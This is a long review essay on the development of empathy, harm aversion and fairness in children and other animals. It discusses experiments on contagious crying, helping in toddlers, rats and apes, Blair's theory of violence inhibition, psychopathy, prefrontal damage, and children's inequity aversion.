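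The control was overdue, but the conclusion seems too strong. The toddlers' average sadness during the crying was 1.05, on a scale where 1 means no expression. Their reactions to crying and to babbling, which isn't unpleasant, did not differ reliably. The video hardly upset them, so it could not show much about why crying sometimes upsets toddlers. Ruffman's group reply that the toddlers did react to laughter, and that earlier experiments also got mild responses. That is fair, but it shows only that toddlers respond to laughter on a screen.

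Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, retested contagious crying in 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom. Each infant heard a minute of crying and a minute of laughing, babbling or an artificial siren with the same pattern of loudness as the crying. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of the nose, which changes with arousal. The temperature changed more for crying than for babbling, and about a quarter of a degree more for crying than for the siren. The infants also looked and sounded more upset by crying than by the siren, though the difference was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. The results were similar at all three sites.

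The comparison with babbling matters most because infants might find any human voice more exciting than a siren. Laughing changed the infants' temperature as much as crying did, so the camera measures arousal rather than sadness. The infants with larger temperature changes were also not the ones who looked more upset. Still, the two measures together make it likely that infants of this age respond to something in crying beyond its unpleasant sound. These results don't show that newborns do the same, because by ten months a baby has had plenty of time to learn what usually accompanies a cry.

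An experiment without any crying provides better evidence of concern. *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* (Liebal, Vaish and colleagues, 2014) describes how 18-month-olds watched one adult take another's necklace while the victim showed no distress. The toddlers looked at her with more concern than at an adult who had kept her necklace, and were later more prosocial towards her. Those who had looked more concerned also did more for her. Since there was no crying to upset them or spread to them, they must have responded to what had happened to her. A dislike of seeing things snatched would not so easily explain why they were nicer to the victim afterwards.

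### What toddlers help with, and what rewards do

Most experiments on helping involve no distress. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* lists the four kinds of problem that Warneken and Tomasello gave 18-month-olds in the experiment with the clothes peg: an object out of reach, an obstacle in the way, a result that came out wrong, and an unsuitable method. Toddlers helped more than in the control in six of the ten tasks. Three of these involved a dropped object, and in the other three the man needed a cabinet opened or had trouble with a stack of books or a box with a flap. The remaining four tasks, involving a cap, a chair, some clips and a rake, showed no reliable difference. To help with the box, a child has to notice that the man is using the wrong method and that there is a better one, so helping in this task depends on understanding as well as willingness.

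According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, infants hand over dropped objects from about 14 months and help with harder problems at 18 to 20 months. Helping someone who is upset generally comes later, and giving up something of one's own to do it comes later still. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which children of 18 and 30 months could lend an adult something they had brought from home, such as a favourite hairpin to hold back her hair or a blanket when she was cold, and some did.

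Warneken and Tomasello also found that material rewards made 20-month-olds less helpful later. The children handed back things that an experimenter had dropped and could not reach, and got a material reward, praise or nothing. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* reports a similar result for three-year-olds' sharing, but also an older experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when an adult promised them a reward. The two findings are compatible. A promised reward gives a child a reason to help now. In what psychologists call overjustification, a child rewarded for something she has already done may conclude that she did it for the reward, and then she has less reason to do it when the rewards stop.

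The experiment is evidence against the idea that toddlers first help others to get material rewards, but it does not show that they help out of concern. Rewards might also reduce a child's pleasure in drawing, a learned activity that benefits nobody in particular.

Audun Dahl and colleagues think that young children's helping develops through adults' encouragement. Such encouragement is common in everyday life. *Happily Unhelpful* quotes the mother of a 23-month-old describing his help around the house: "usually unhelpful, but I praise him for helping anyway while correcting". According to Ruffman and colleagues, toddlers also help more if their mothers talk about emotions or their parents have stressed kindness.

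Jensen and colleagues cite contrary evidence that toddlers' helping in the laboratory does not depend on whether a parent is present or encourages them. But encouragement during a test is different from a year of encouragement at home. Dahl's group encouraged and praised half of a sample of infants aged 13 to 18 months for helping. This made the youngest infants more helpful, even in later trials without encouragement, but made no difference to the older ones. Encouragement seems to matter when infants are starting to help, and it may already have had its effect by 18 or 20 months, when Warneken and Tomasello tested them. That would fit both sets of results. Encouragement may create the willingness to help, or it may only show a willing infant what to do.

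### Rats that open doors

Rats will free a trapped cagemate even though, unlike children, they get no praise for helping. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube that the free rat could open from outside. After several sessions the free rats learned to open it quickly. They did not open tubes that were empty or held an object. They kept freeing the cagemate even when it came out into a separate arena, where they could not join it. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both tubes and usually shared the chocolate.

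Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected that the rats may have freed their cagemates to have someone to play with, which an empty tube could not provide. In their own experiment, rats were keener to open the door when doing so gave them contact with the other rat. The test with the separate arena does not rule this out, because a rat that has learned to open the door for company may keep opening it out of habit. A fair test has to prevent contact from the start.

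Rats that free a companion may want company rather than to help, and researchers have tried several ways to separate these motives. Charron, Talbot and colleagues (2024) review these methods in *In search of prosociality in rodents*, along with 80 studies of rodents' cooperation, helping and sharing. Some researchers put a wire mesh between the rats. Cox and Reichel (2020) let rats release a companion from water, which rats dislike, into a separate compartment, and the rats did so even when they could not interact with it. In another water experiment, by Nobuya Sato and colleagues, rats opened the door for a soaked cagemate but not for a dry, calm one. A dry cagemate is just as good company, so the soaked rat's distress must have made a difference.

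Together these experiments make it hard to maintain that rats open doors only for company, but they are much weaker evidence that rats feel concern. A soaked or trapped rat may squeak and struggle, and another rat may just want that to stop, as Ben wanted the howling to stop. A rat in an arena can move to the far side but can't leave, so few of these experiments properly test whether it would leave instead of helping. Rats and mice certainly seem to catch fear from each other. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which both species froze when they watched another animal receive shocks. Many of the studies in the 2024 review also failed to report basic details such as the animals' sex, strain or housing, which may affect whether they help.

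In 2025 several laboratories reported a response in mice that is harder to explain as personal distress. When untrained mice found a cagemate under anaesthetic, they sniffed and groomed it, then bit at its mouth and pulled its tongue. They did this more for a familiar mouse than for a stranger, and it helped the unconscious mouse breathe and wake sooner. An unconscious mouse doesn't squeak, struggle or play, so neither a wish for quiet nor a wish for immediate play explains the behaviour well. The mice may still have been trying to get a response from a companion that had gone strangely still. It is unclear whether they were trying to revive it, because an action can help another animal without the actor understanding why.

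### Apes that help and console

Chimpanzees will also hand things to people. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda passed a stick to a person they hardly knew when he reached for it through the bars. They did this about as readily as 18-month-old children in a similar test, whether or not he rewarded them and even when it took some effort. In another experiment, the chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

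Jensen and colleagues suggest less generous explanations. Captive chimpanzees may have learned to hand objects back to people, and one that opens a door for another may enjoy the distraction or want the begging to stop. Requests do seem to matter. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put two chimpanzees in neighbouring booths. One had a straw but needed a stick, and the other had a stick but needed a straw. The chimpanzees passed tools across mostly when the partner gestured or called for them. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* adds that subordinates helped dominant partners more than the reverse, which looks a little like deference. Responding to a request need not be selfish, since the helper also learns from it what the other wants.

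Liebal and colleagues adapted the necklace experiment to look for concern. An ape watched an experimenter hold out grapes to its neighbour, then pull them back and eat them. In the comparison condition, the neighbour got the grapes. The experimenter then put slices of banana out of the neighbour's reach and gave the watching ape three sticks, any of which the neighbour could have used to rake them in. If apes feel concern for a victim, they should pass more sticks after the teasing. They passed sticks in only 11 per cent of all trials. Among 27 pairs of chimpanzees, one passed a stick after the teasing and three did after the neighbour got the grapes. At Leipzig zoo, 8 of 18 pairs of orangutans passed one in each condition. Only the orangutans at a centre in Indonesia helped more after the teasing, in 4 of 11 pairs compared with none in the other condition, but four transfers are weak evidence.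 However, losing a few grapes may be too mild a misfortune for an ape to pity, so the experiment is better evidence that apes seldom give away sticks than that they never feel concern.

Consolation is friendly contact that a bystander offers to an individual in distress. *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb, Romero and colleagues, 2017) examined how chimpanzees console victims of recent attacks, using records of over 3,000 conflicts among 44 chimpanzees over nearly ten years. Chimpanzees consoled relatives and close companions most. Some individuals also consoled more than others, and general friendliness did not explain the difference, since the analysis accounted for how much contact each one usually sought.

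To see whether the differences lasted, Webb and colleagues studied the 22 chimpanzees that had passed from one age group to another. They compared how often each chimpanzee consoled others, when it had the opportunity, in its youngest and oldest recorded periods. The correlation between the two periods was 0.61. With so few animals, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.8, but the ranking was at least moderately stable. Webb's group does not know why, though genes, mothering and social life are all possible explanations. Bonobos raised by their mothers console more than orphans do. Chimpanzees that consoled often were also better integrated into their groups, but it is unclear whether consoling leads to integration or integration leads to consoling.

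Consoling others consistently for years could reflect a bold or outgoing temperament rather than empathy, and Webb and colleagues themselves suggest that extraversion may play a part. Bystanders may instead console a victim to stop it from taking out its anger on them. The most vulnerable animals might then be expected to console most, but low-ranking chimpanzees consoled less than middle-ranking ones. This is some evidence against self-protection, unless approaching a recent victim is too risky for low-ranking animals. Knowing who benefits would help identify the motive, but Webb and colleagues cite evidence that consolation calms the victim, while Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that it may benefit the consoler more.

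### Where the likeness stops

Chimpanzee infants and juveniles console others more than adolescents and adults do, and researchers have found the same in bonobos and gorillas. Hoffman's account would lead one to expect the opposite, because understanding grows with age. Webb and colleagues suggest that young chimpanzees may be less choosy about whom they comfort, or may run less risk because older relatives protect them. Rats also appear to become choosier with age. According to Charron and colleagues' 2024 review, adolescent rats help both members of their own group and outsiders, while adults tend to help only their own group.

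Children may also become more selective in their sympathy as they grow. The psychologist Dale Hay proposed that helping declines after infancy because children learn rules about who deserves it. *The development of sympathy from 5 to 7 years* cites a study in which girls became more concerned about their mothers' distress between 16 and 22 months and less concerned about a stranger's. In another study, children aged four to eight were more willing to help a child who was not to blame for the trouble and who had helped them before, and these considerations mattered more with age. So in all three species, sympathy may be broader early in life than later. But older animals' choices seem to follow familiarity and kinship, while older children also consider who was at fault. There is no evidence that rats or apes refuse to comfort a companion because it started a fight.

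Children also help with a wider range of needs than chimpanzees do, and from an earlier age. In Warneken and Tomasello's original experiment, the chimpanzees fetched objects but, unlike the toddlers, did not clear obstacles or correct the man's mistakes. Jensen and colleagues report that twelve-month-old infants will point to show an adult where a lost object is, although they gain nothing by it. The difference may lie in understanding as much as in kindness, since a chimpanzee that doesn't grasp what a man with a stack of books is trying to do wouldn't know how to help him.

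The clearest gap between children and other animals is at the highest stage of Hoffman's sequence. A trapped rat, a chimpanzee that has just been in a fight and an unconscious mouse are all in trouble in the helper's presence. By 18 months, a child can respond to someone's loss even when that person shows little distress. A ten-year-old can feel sorry for a cheerful classmate whose father is in prison, but she needs to know something about his life, and usually someone has to tell her.

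## Aversion to harming others, and what happens when it fails to form

Most of the toddlers, apes and rats in the experiments on helping had not caused the victim's trouble, but a child who bites her brother has caused his howl. Harm aversion would make her reluctant to bite him again. The British psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that the howl itself produces this reluctance. His theory has shaped much of the research on people who hurt others without seeming to mind, and it suggests that some of them may also misunderstand what makes hurting people wrong.

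### From the victim's cry to the act

A dog that is losing a fight may roll over and show its throat, and the winner usually stops. Drawing on research into animal fights, Blair suggested that humans have a similar reaction, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism, and that sad or frightened faces and the sound of crying trigger it.

Suppose two-year-old Mia pulls her brother's hair to make him drop a toy. He screams and his face crumples. She finds his distress unpleasant, which she didn't have to learn, and lets go. After this happens a few more times, she comes to associate pulling his hair with the unpleasant feeling, much as a dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell. Eventually she becomes averse to the act itself. When she reaches for his hair, or only thinks of it, she feels uneasy and stops before he has made a sound.

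This could also explain why children treat some acts as wrong regardless of the rules. Hitting and biting make victims cry, so children come to feel bad about these acts, and a teacher's permission does not remove that feeling. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so children think it is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In later versions of the theory, Blair located the learning in the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. He thought that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex then uses this learning when a person makes a choice.

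This mechanism doesn't require Mia to have a theory of mind, or even to know that a scream expresses pain. If Ruffman and colleagues are right that toddlers mostly react to crying as an unpleasant noise, she could still learn to avoid causing it. But she could learn in the same way to avoid a toy that blares when she presses it, and nobody would call that reluctance to hurt the toy. So the theory needs a further claim, either that other people's distress affects us differently from other unpleasant things, or that children later connect the feeling with the victim. A connection like this may form early. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched one character attack another and then preferred the victim, although the victim had shown no distress.

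Harm aversion also differs from empathic concern. If Mia's brother falls off a chair, concern would move her to comfort him, while an aversion to hurting him would give her no reason to do anything. Fear of punishment differs from both, because it should fade when no adult is around and should apply to drawing on the wall as much as to pulling hair. These motives are hard to separate in family life because the brother's scream and the mother's scolding tend to come together. Animal experiments can separate them because the experimenter can let an animal hurt its neighbour and never punish it.

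### Monkeys and rats that gave up food

In an early test reported in 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then arranged for the chain that gave more food to shock another monkey in full view. Most of the monkeys switched to the other chain. After seeing a companion shocked, one monkey pulled neither chain for five days and another for twelve. Monkeys held back more if they knew the victim or had received shocks themselves. Going hungry for days suggests a strong aversion, but the experiment does not show whether the monkeys were trying to spare their companion or avoid an upsetting sight.

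Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues ran a better-controlled version in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020). A rat could press either of two levers for one sugar pellet, and one lever took about twice as much force as the other. After finding out which lever each rat preferred, the experimenters made that lever also give a one-second foot shock to a rat in the next compartment. Each rat then had 60 free choices over three days. As a group, the rats pressed the preferred lever less often once it shocked the neighbour, and males and females did not reliably differ.

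The group result came largely from nine of the 24 rats, which clearly switched, cutting their use of the harmful lever by 25 to 80 per cent. When the experimenters later turned off the shocks and offered three pellets for the less popular lever, the other rats moved to it as readily as these nine did, so they had not simply been slow to change their habits.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues tested whether a neighbour's distress is enough to make a rat avoid its usual lever. They took the sequences of shocks that the eight strongest switchers had given and replayed them to the neighbours of eight other rats. The shocks came after a random delay, whichever lever the rat had pressed. The victims froze and called about as much as before, but none of the eight rats switched. This fits Blair's theory well, because a rat can only learn to avoid an act if the distress follows the act.

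On the first day of shocks, the switchers were already slower than the other rats to collect their pellet after shocking the neighbour, and they left the food sooner. How loudly the victim squeaked and how long it froze did not predict switching. Switching seems to have depended on how strongly the rat giving the shocks reacted to the victim. Blair's theory explains the difference between callous people and others in the same way.

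One result fits the theory less well. Before the experiment, every rat had received four shocks itself. When the experimenters skipped these shocks for another 14 rats, only two switched, and the group showed no reliable change. Blair assumed that the reaction to distress is unlearned, but a rat may need to have been hurt before it responds much to another rat's distress. Hernandez-Lallement's group acknowledge that the evidence for this is not very strong, and suggest that any frightening experience might have made the rats more sensitive.

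The rats' restraint had limits. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues tested new rats with a harmful lever that gave more food than the harmless one. Three of seven rats still switched to the harmless lever when the harmful one gave two pellets against one, but none of 11 did when it gave three against one. If those 11 had been as likely to switch as the rats in the main experiment, the chance that none would switch was less than one per cent, so the extra food probably did overcome their reluctance. Habit could overcome it too. The experimenters trained another 21 rats for an average of 480 extra trials, until they pressed a favourite lever more than 80 per cent of the time, and these rats showed no reliable change when pressing it began to hurt a neighbour.

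Few laboratories have repeated this work. Charron and colleagues describe a later version by Hess and colleagues, in which one lever gave the rat food and shocked its neighbour, and the other did neither. Female rats tended to give more shocks than males, a difference the 2020 study had not found.

### Whose pain the rat avoids

Hernandez-Lallement's group do not claim that their rats were altruistic. The neighbour's reaction may have reminded a rat of its own shocks and made it afraid for itself, and it may have changed levers to relieve that fear. Rats will also change levers to avoid loud noises or bright light. On this view the rat is like a driver who slows down outside a school because he was once fined there, and so makes the children safer without thinking about them.

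*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues, including Blair, 2018) provides some support for this view. The researchers measured dopamine in part of the brain's reward system, where it generally rises when events turn out better than expected. In one task, rats could spare either themselves or a neighbour a shock by not pressing a lever for food. They sometimes held back for the neighbour's sake, and dopamine rose when they did, but less than when they spared themselves. In another task, a sound warned that one of two rats was about to get a shock, and five seconds later a light showed which. A rat's dopamine rose when the light showed that the other rat would be shocked, which looks like relief. A rat can presumably feel relief for itself and still dislike what happens to its neighbour, but these rats clearly cared more about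 their own safety.

The brain evidence in the lever study points to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain on its inner surface. In both rats and humans, it responds to another's pain as well as one's own. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues injected this region with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in 11 rats and with salt water in 12 others. The rats given muscimol kept pressing the harmful lever more than the others did. Both groups froze about equally and spent similar amounts of time near the neighbour, so the drug had not made the rats generally sluggish or unsociable.

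The natural interpretation is that these rats no longer shared the victim's pain and so had nothing to avoid. Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022) offer another in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, which describes recordings from 139 neurons in the anterior cingulate while rats or their neighbours received sugar, a shock or nothing. Activity rose when a neighbour was about to get a shock, but only if there was a neighbour in the box. It also rose when the rat itself was about to get sugar, and the neurons that responded more to shocks tended to respond more to sugar. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the region mainly directs attention to important events, although some of its neurons responded only to shocks or only to rewards. A rat without a working anterior cingulate might therefore fail to notice that its own lever is hurting the neighbour.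 The muscimol experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the rats received the drug in every session from the baseline on, and it could have affected noticing, learning or choosing.

### Children who react weakly to distress

If children learn not to hurt people by seeing their victims' distress, those who barely react to distress should learn this less well. Psychologists have looked for such children among those with conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of violating other people's rights or the rules for their age. In *Cultivating conscience*, Tuck and Glenn (2021) describe a subgroup with callous-unemotional traits, as defined in the American psychiatric manual DSM-5. To be included, a child must have shown at least two of four signs for a year, in several settings and relationships: lack of remorse, lack of empathy, indifference to how well they do at school or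 elsewhere, and shallow emotions. These children are more likely than others with conduct disorder to plan their aggression for some gain.

According to Tuck and Glenn, children with psychopathic traits can usually work out what other people think and feel, but are much less moved by it. A boy with these traits may know exactly which remark will make his sister cry, but her crying gives him little reason not to say it. In brain scans, these children's amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded less than usual to signs of distress. Other studies found weaker activity in the amygdala, and in the anterior cingulate cortex and insula, two regions involved in feeling pain, while such children watched people suffer.

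This is roughly what Blair's theory predicts, but a scan of a ten-year-old can't show whether the weak response came before the harmful behaviour. A boy who has made many children cry may have got used to it, so his weak response could be a result of his behaviour. The amygdala's role can also be interpreted in more than one way, because Vázquez and colleagues report that its neurons, too, respond to unexpected events whether they are good or bad. These children may feel little when they attend to a crying face, or they may attend to it less. To find out whether the weak response comes first, researchers would need to measure babies' reactions to distress, before the babies could hurt anyone much, and see which of them later became callous.

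Callousness may also have more than one origin. Tuck and Glenn cite research that distinguishes a largely inherited lack of feeling from a similar condition that develops in response to rejection or abuse. In the second condition, an aversion to harm may have formed normally and then weakened, because a child who is often hurt may do better to stop reacting. Blair's account fits the inherited form more easily.

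Tuck and Glenn go further and say that these young people lack the innate moral intuitions on which conscience depends. They use this claim to argue for compulsory treatment in some cases. The scans show only weaker responses to other people's pain, which does not establish that these young people lack moral intuitions or that such intuitions are innate.

### Whether psychopaths know what is moral

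Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and a lack of guilt with manipulativeness and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. If psychopaths never learned to feel bad about hurting people, they might see the rule against hitting as just another rule. In 1995 Blair tested this idea on psychiatric patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. He used the moral/conventional distinction, which separates acts that are wrong whatever the rules say from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

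According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in Blair's small sample did not reliably make this distinction, but their mistakes were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Someone who feels nothing about a victim should treat hair-pulling like talking in class and say that permission makes it acceptable. Blair's patients tended to say that nothing became acceptable, whoever gave permission. They may have wanted to look reformed. A patient who hopes for release has reason to condemn everything, whether or not they can tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

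In a better test, participants couldn't do well by condemning everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) used such a test, requiring 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy to choose which kind of wrong each act was. Their total psychopathy scores were not reliably related to how well they did.

This study is the stronger of the two because it is larger and its results are harder to fake, and it makes it hard to maintain that psychopaths in general cannot tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Blair could still be partly right, however. A total psychopathy score combines coldness with impulsiveness and a criminal record, so it may hide a weaker link between coldness and the errors. The task may also have measured whether offenders know what other people consider moral, which they could learn from books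 or other people. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal standards. American online workers read moral dilemmas and said either whether they found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's, so this evidence does not clearly favour either side.

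Other research points to a gap between judging and acting. The title of one study states its main finding: *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that most dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything, and so don't test judgements about frightening or upsetting someone. This objection is reasonable, but if psychopaths can apply the principles, they have learned a good deal of morality despite reacting weakly to distress, so Blair's mechanism cannot be the only way to learn it.

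### Prefrontal damage early and late

Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also offer evidence about what emotion contributes to moral learning. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Their intelligence was largely normal, but they showed little empathy or remorse, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what is right.

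Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of patient more directly in 2014. They asked people with ventromedial damage about simple situations in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting another person. Patients injured in childhood or adolescence approved of the selfish act more often than healthy people did, while those injured as adults rejected it as often as healthy people.

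The pattern is surprising because young brains usually recover better. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder intellectual problems but worse social and moral reasoning. A possible explanation comes from *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a patient whose brain had formed abnormally in this region before birth. The region may help a child learn which situations go with which emotions. An adult who loses it can draw on years of such learning that an infant has not had.

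This suggests that people need emotion more to acquire moral knowledge than to retain it. For Mia, her brother's scream would have to feel bad while she was learning that hair-pulling is wrong. If she damaged that brain region at 40, she would still know that hair-pulling is wrong, though the knowledge might restrain her less.

Late damage does seem to affect the aversion to harming others. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that patients with ventromedial damage, especially on the right, are indifferent when people break moral rules and have little empathy for the victims. In a study of dementia, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, patients who were less averse to harming others tended to have a thinner cortex in and around this region on the right side. Aversion to harming oneself showed no such link, but the sample was small and the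 estimates are rough, so the two kinds of aversion may not differ in this respect. If the link is real, people need this part of the brain to keep their aversion to harming others as well as to acquire it. Early and late damage would then differ only in how they affect moral knowledge.

### How much the early cases can prove

Anderson studied only two such patients. Even if only half of all children with such injuries turned out like them, two children picked at random would both do so a quarter of the time. These two were not picked at random either, since doctors are more likely to study and write about a patient who lies and steals than one who grew up to be considerate. Taber-Thomas's group was larger but still small. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* adds that the effects may appear only when life becomes more demanding, so a researcher who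 tests a child at six may miss them.

A difficult childhood could also produce such results, but that explanation fits Anderson's two patients less well than it fits most such cases. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had siblings who behaved normally, so bad parenting is an unlikely cause. The patients' own behaviour would still have changed how other people treated them.

Early damage may also affect more of the brain than a scan of the injury shows. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes that distant parts of the brain may need signals from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally. It mentions a child whose left prefrontal lobe was damaged at age seven and who later had abnormal blood flow on both sides. If early injuries do affect more of the brain than adult injuries, comparing the two would provide little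 evidence about emotion in particular.

Even damage confined to this region would affect more than a person's response to others' distress. Patients with early damage also tend to ignore the future consequences of their choices, and repeated attempts to correct their behaviour fail. A child with such damage might learn as little from being sent to her room or losing her pocket money as from her brother's scream. Her moral ignorance would then come from a general difficulty in learning from consequences, and Blair's mechanism would be only one of the things that had failed.

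Almost any kind of knowledge would show a similar asymmetry. Someone who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, while a child born deaf has great trouble learning to speak without special help. Hearing matters more for acquiring speech than for retaining it, but deaf children can learn a sign language instead. To show that emotion is necessary for moral knowledge, researchers would have to rule out a comparable alternative. Anderson's patients apparently did not find one, although they had normal intelligence and attentive parents. This is perhaps the best evidence that emotion plays a special role in acquiring moral knowledge.

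Adult cases can also be misleading because researchers seldom know what the patients were like before. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* studied people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. Their moral reasoning was poorer than that of healthy people, but the patients who reasoned worst also reported more delinquency from before the illness. Some of them may never have reasoned well, so their poor reasoning may not be evidence that adults can lose moral knowledge.

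Psychopaths are the hardest cases for the inference. If they have reacted weakly to other people's distress since childhood and can still sort moral wrongs from conventional ones, a person can acquire at least that much moral knowledge without much of the feeling. A defender could reply that psychopaths have some feeling, while the patients with early lesions had less, or that sorting acts correctly is a shallow kind of knowledge. Researchers could test both replies by giving both groups the same tasks, including the forced-choice one, and measuring their reactions to distress. For now, it is more plausible that a victim's distress normally helps children learn that hurting people is wrong than that they need it to learn this.

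## Fairness in children and other animals

A girl who gets one biscuit while her brother gets four may howl, even though she has not been harmed. Psychologists study such reactions by offering children and animals unequal shares and seeing which ones they refuse. Many children refuse the smaller share from about the age of four or five, and in some societies they later refuse the larger share too. In a famous experiment, monkeys also refused a poor reward when their neighbour got a better one, but a reanalysis published in 2024 casts doubt on whether they refused because of the neighbour.

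### Four things called fairness

Suppose a grandfather gives one sweet to Nina and four to her brother Leo. Their baby sister may look surprised because she expected them to get the same number. Nina objects to getting less, which is called disadvantageous inequity aversion. Leo may also object, although he got more, which is called advantageous inequity aversion. A cousin who gets no sweets either way may think the grandfather was wrong to divide them unequally, whichever child got more.

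People call all of these reactions a sense of fairness, but any of them can occur without the others. The baby may expect equal shares only because she usually sees them, and she might not mind when the shares differ. Nina may be envious, and might have been delighted with four. Only the cousin clearly applies a standard to everyone, and that standard doesn't have to be equality. By about age three, children who hear a story about two workers tend to say that the one who did more should get more.

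### What a refusal costs

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put the two kinds of inequity aversion into one formula. If a person receives $x$ and someone else receives $y$, the value of the outcome to her is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ measures how much she dislikes having less, and $\beta$ how much she dislikes having more. Researchers usually assume that $\beta$ is below 1, because someone with a higher $\beta$ would throw away one of her own sweets to reduce her lead.

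Now suppose Nina can accept or refuse an offer, and if she refuses, neither child gets anything, so refusing is worth 0 to her. An offer of one sweet for her and four for Leo is worth $1 - 3\alpha$, so she refuses if $\alpha$ is more than 1/3. An offer of four for her and one for Leo is worth $4 - 3\beta$, so she refuses only if $\beta$ is more than 4/3, which is above the usual limit. No $\beta$ below 1 could make her refuse a larger share of any size, because the gap between the children is never bigger than the number of sweets she would give up. If children do refuse the larger share, they probably have another reason, such as a norm they feel bound by or a wish to look fair.

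The formula also shows that accepting an unequal split is weak evidence of not minding the inequality. If Nina's weights were both 1/2, she would dislike having more as much as having less, but she would still refuse a split that gave her one and her partner four, and accept the reverse.

Children's choices seem to involve a trade-off of this kind. In *Exploring disadvantageous inequality aversion in children*, Williams and Moore (2014) let four- and six-year-olds choose between equal and unequal divisions. When the children had to give something up for equality, they chose it more often if the alternative would have left them with much less than the other recipient. When they gave up nothing, the size of the gap made no difference. The formula predicts both results, since any dislike of having less is enough to make a child choose equality when it requires no sacrifice.

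### Which offers children refuse

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, tested 178 pairs of children aged four to eight in Boston-area parks. The children in each pair were strangers. They sat face to face at a device with two trays of sweets, and one child controlled its two handles. The green handle tipped the sweets on each tray to the child beside it, and the red handle tipped them all into a covered bowl, so neither child got any. Because an adult set out the sweets, pulling the red handle would not punish the other child for being mean.

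Each child who could accept or refuse offers got six equal offers and six unequal ones. The unequal offers always gave some of these children one sweet and the other child four, and gave the rest four sweets and the other child one. Some children refused sweets because they disliked the colour, so Blake and McAuliffe counted the children who refused more unequal offers than equal ones.

| Age | Refused one against four more often than equal offers | Refused four against one more often than equal offers |
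|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 21 |
| 5 | 15 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| 6 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 17 |
| 7 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 20 |
| 8 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 13 |

There were only thirteen eight-year-olds, but about half of them gave up at least 16 sweets each, and several gave up 24 by refusing all six of the larger shares. In a later experiment with 60 more pairs, eight- and nine-year-olds also refused larger shares more often than equal ones, while younger children seldom refused the larger shares.

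Younger children might also think the larger share unfair but be unable to resist taking four sweets. Blake and McAuliffe doubt this, because in a practice round the four- to six-year-olds accepted one sweet when the other child got none as readily as equal offers. But the practice round was only a slightly easier test, since by the formula a child refuses one sweet against none only if $\beta$ is more than 1.

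Two other findings they cite are better evidence that young children like having more. In one study, three- to five-year-olds looked unhappy when they got fewer stickers than another child and happy when they got more. In several other studies, children chose between keeping two sweets and sharing them equally with another child. A child with a $\beta$ of just over 1/2 would share, but children under eight generally kept both sweets when the other child was a stranger. Even at eight, only 12 per cent shared with a child from a different class, while about half shared with a classmate.

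It is harder to say why eight-year-olds refuse the larger share. Some mentioned fairness without being asked, and one said, "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair". But parents and other people were watching, and children begin to care about their reputation between about six and eight, so they may have wanted to look fair. *Time pressure increases children’s aversion to advantageous inequity* reports that Canadian children aged four to ten became more averse to having more when they were hurried in a tablet version of the game. If children refused the larger share because they had worked out how it would look, hurrying them should have made them refuse less. The result is some evidence against deliberate calculation, though a child who has learned to look fair may do it without thinking.

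*The Development of Inequity Aversion*, which reports three studies of 501 children, found that seven- and eight-year-olds were more willing than four- to six-year-olds to create a division that left themselves with less. In the Boston game, however, older children refused the smaller share more often. The results probably differ because of who made the division, since a child may feel slighted when an adult gives her less but is being generous when she gives herself less.

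### The game without a partner

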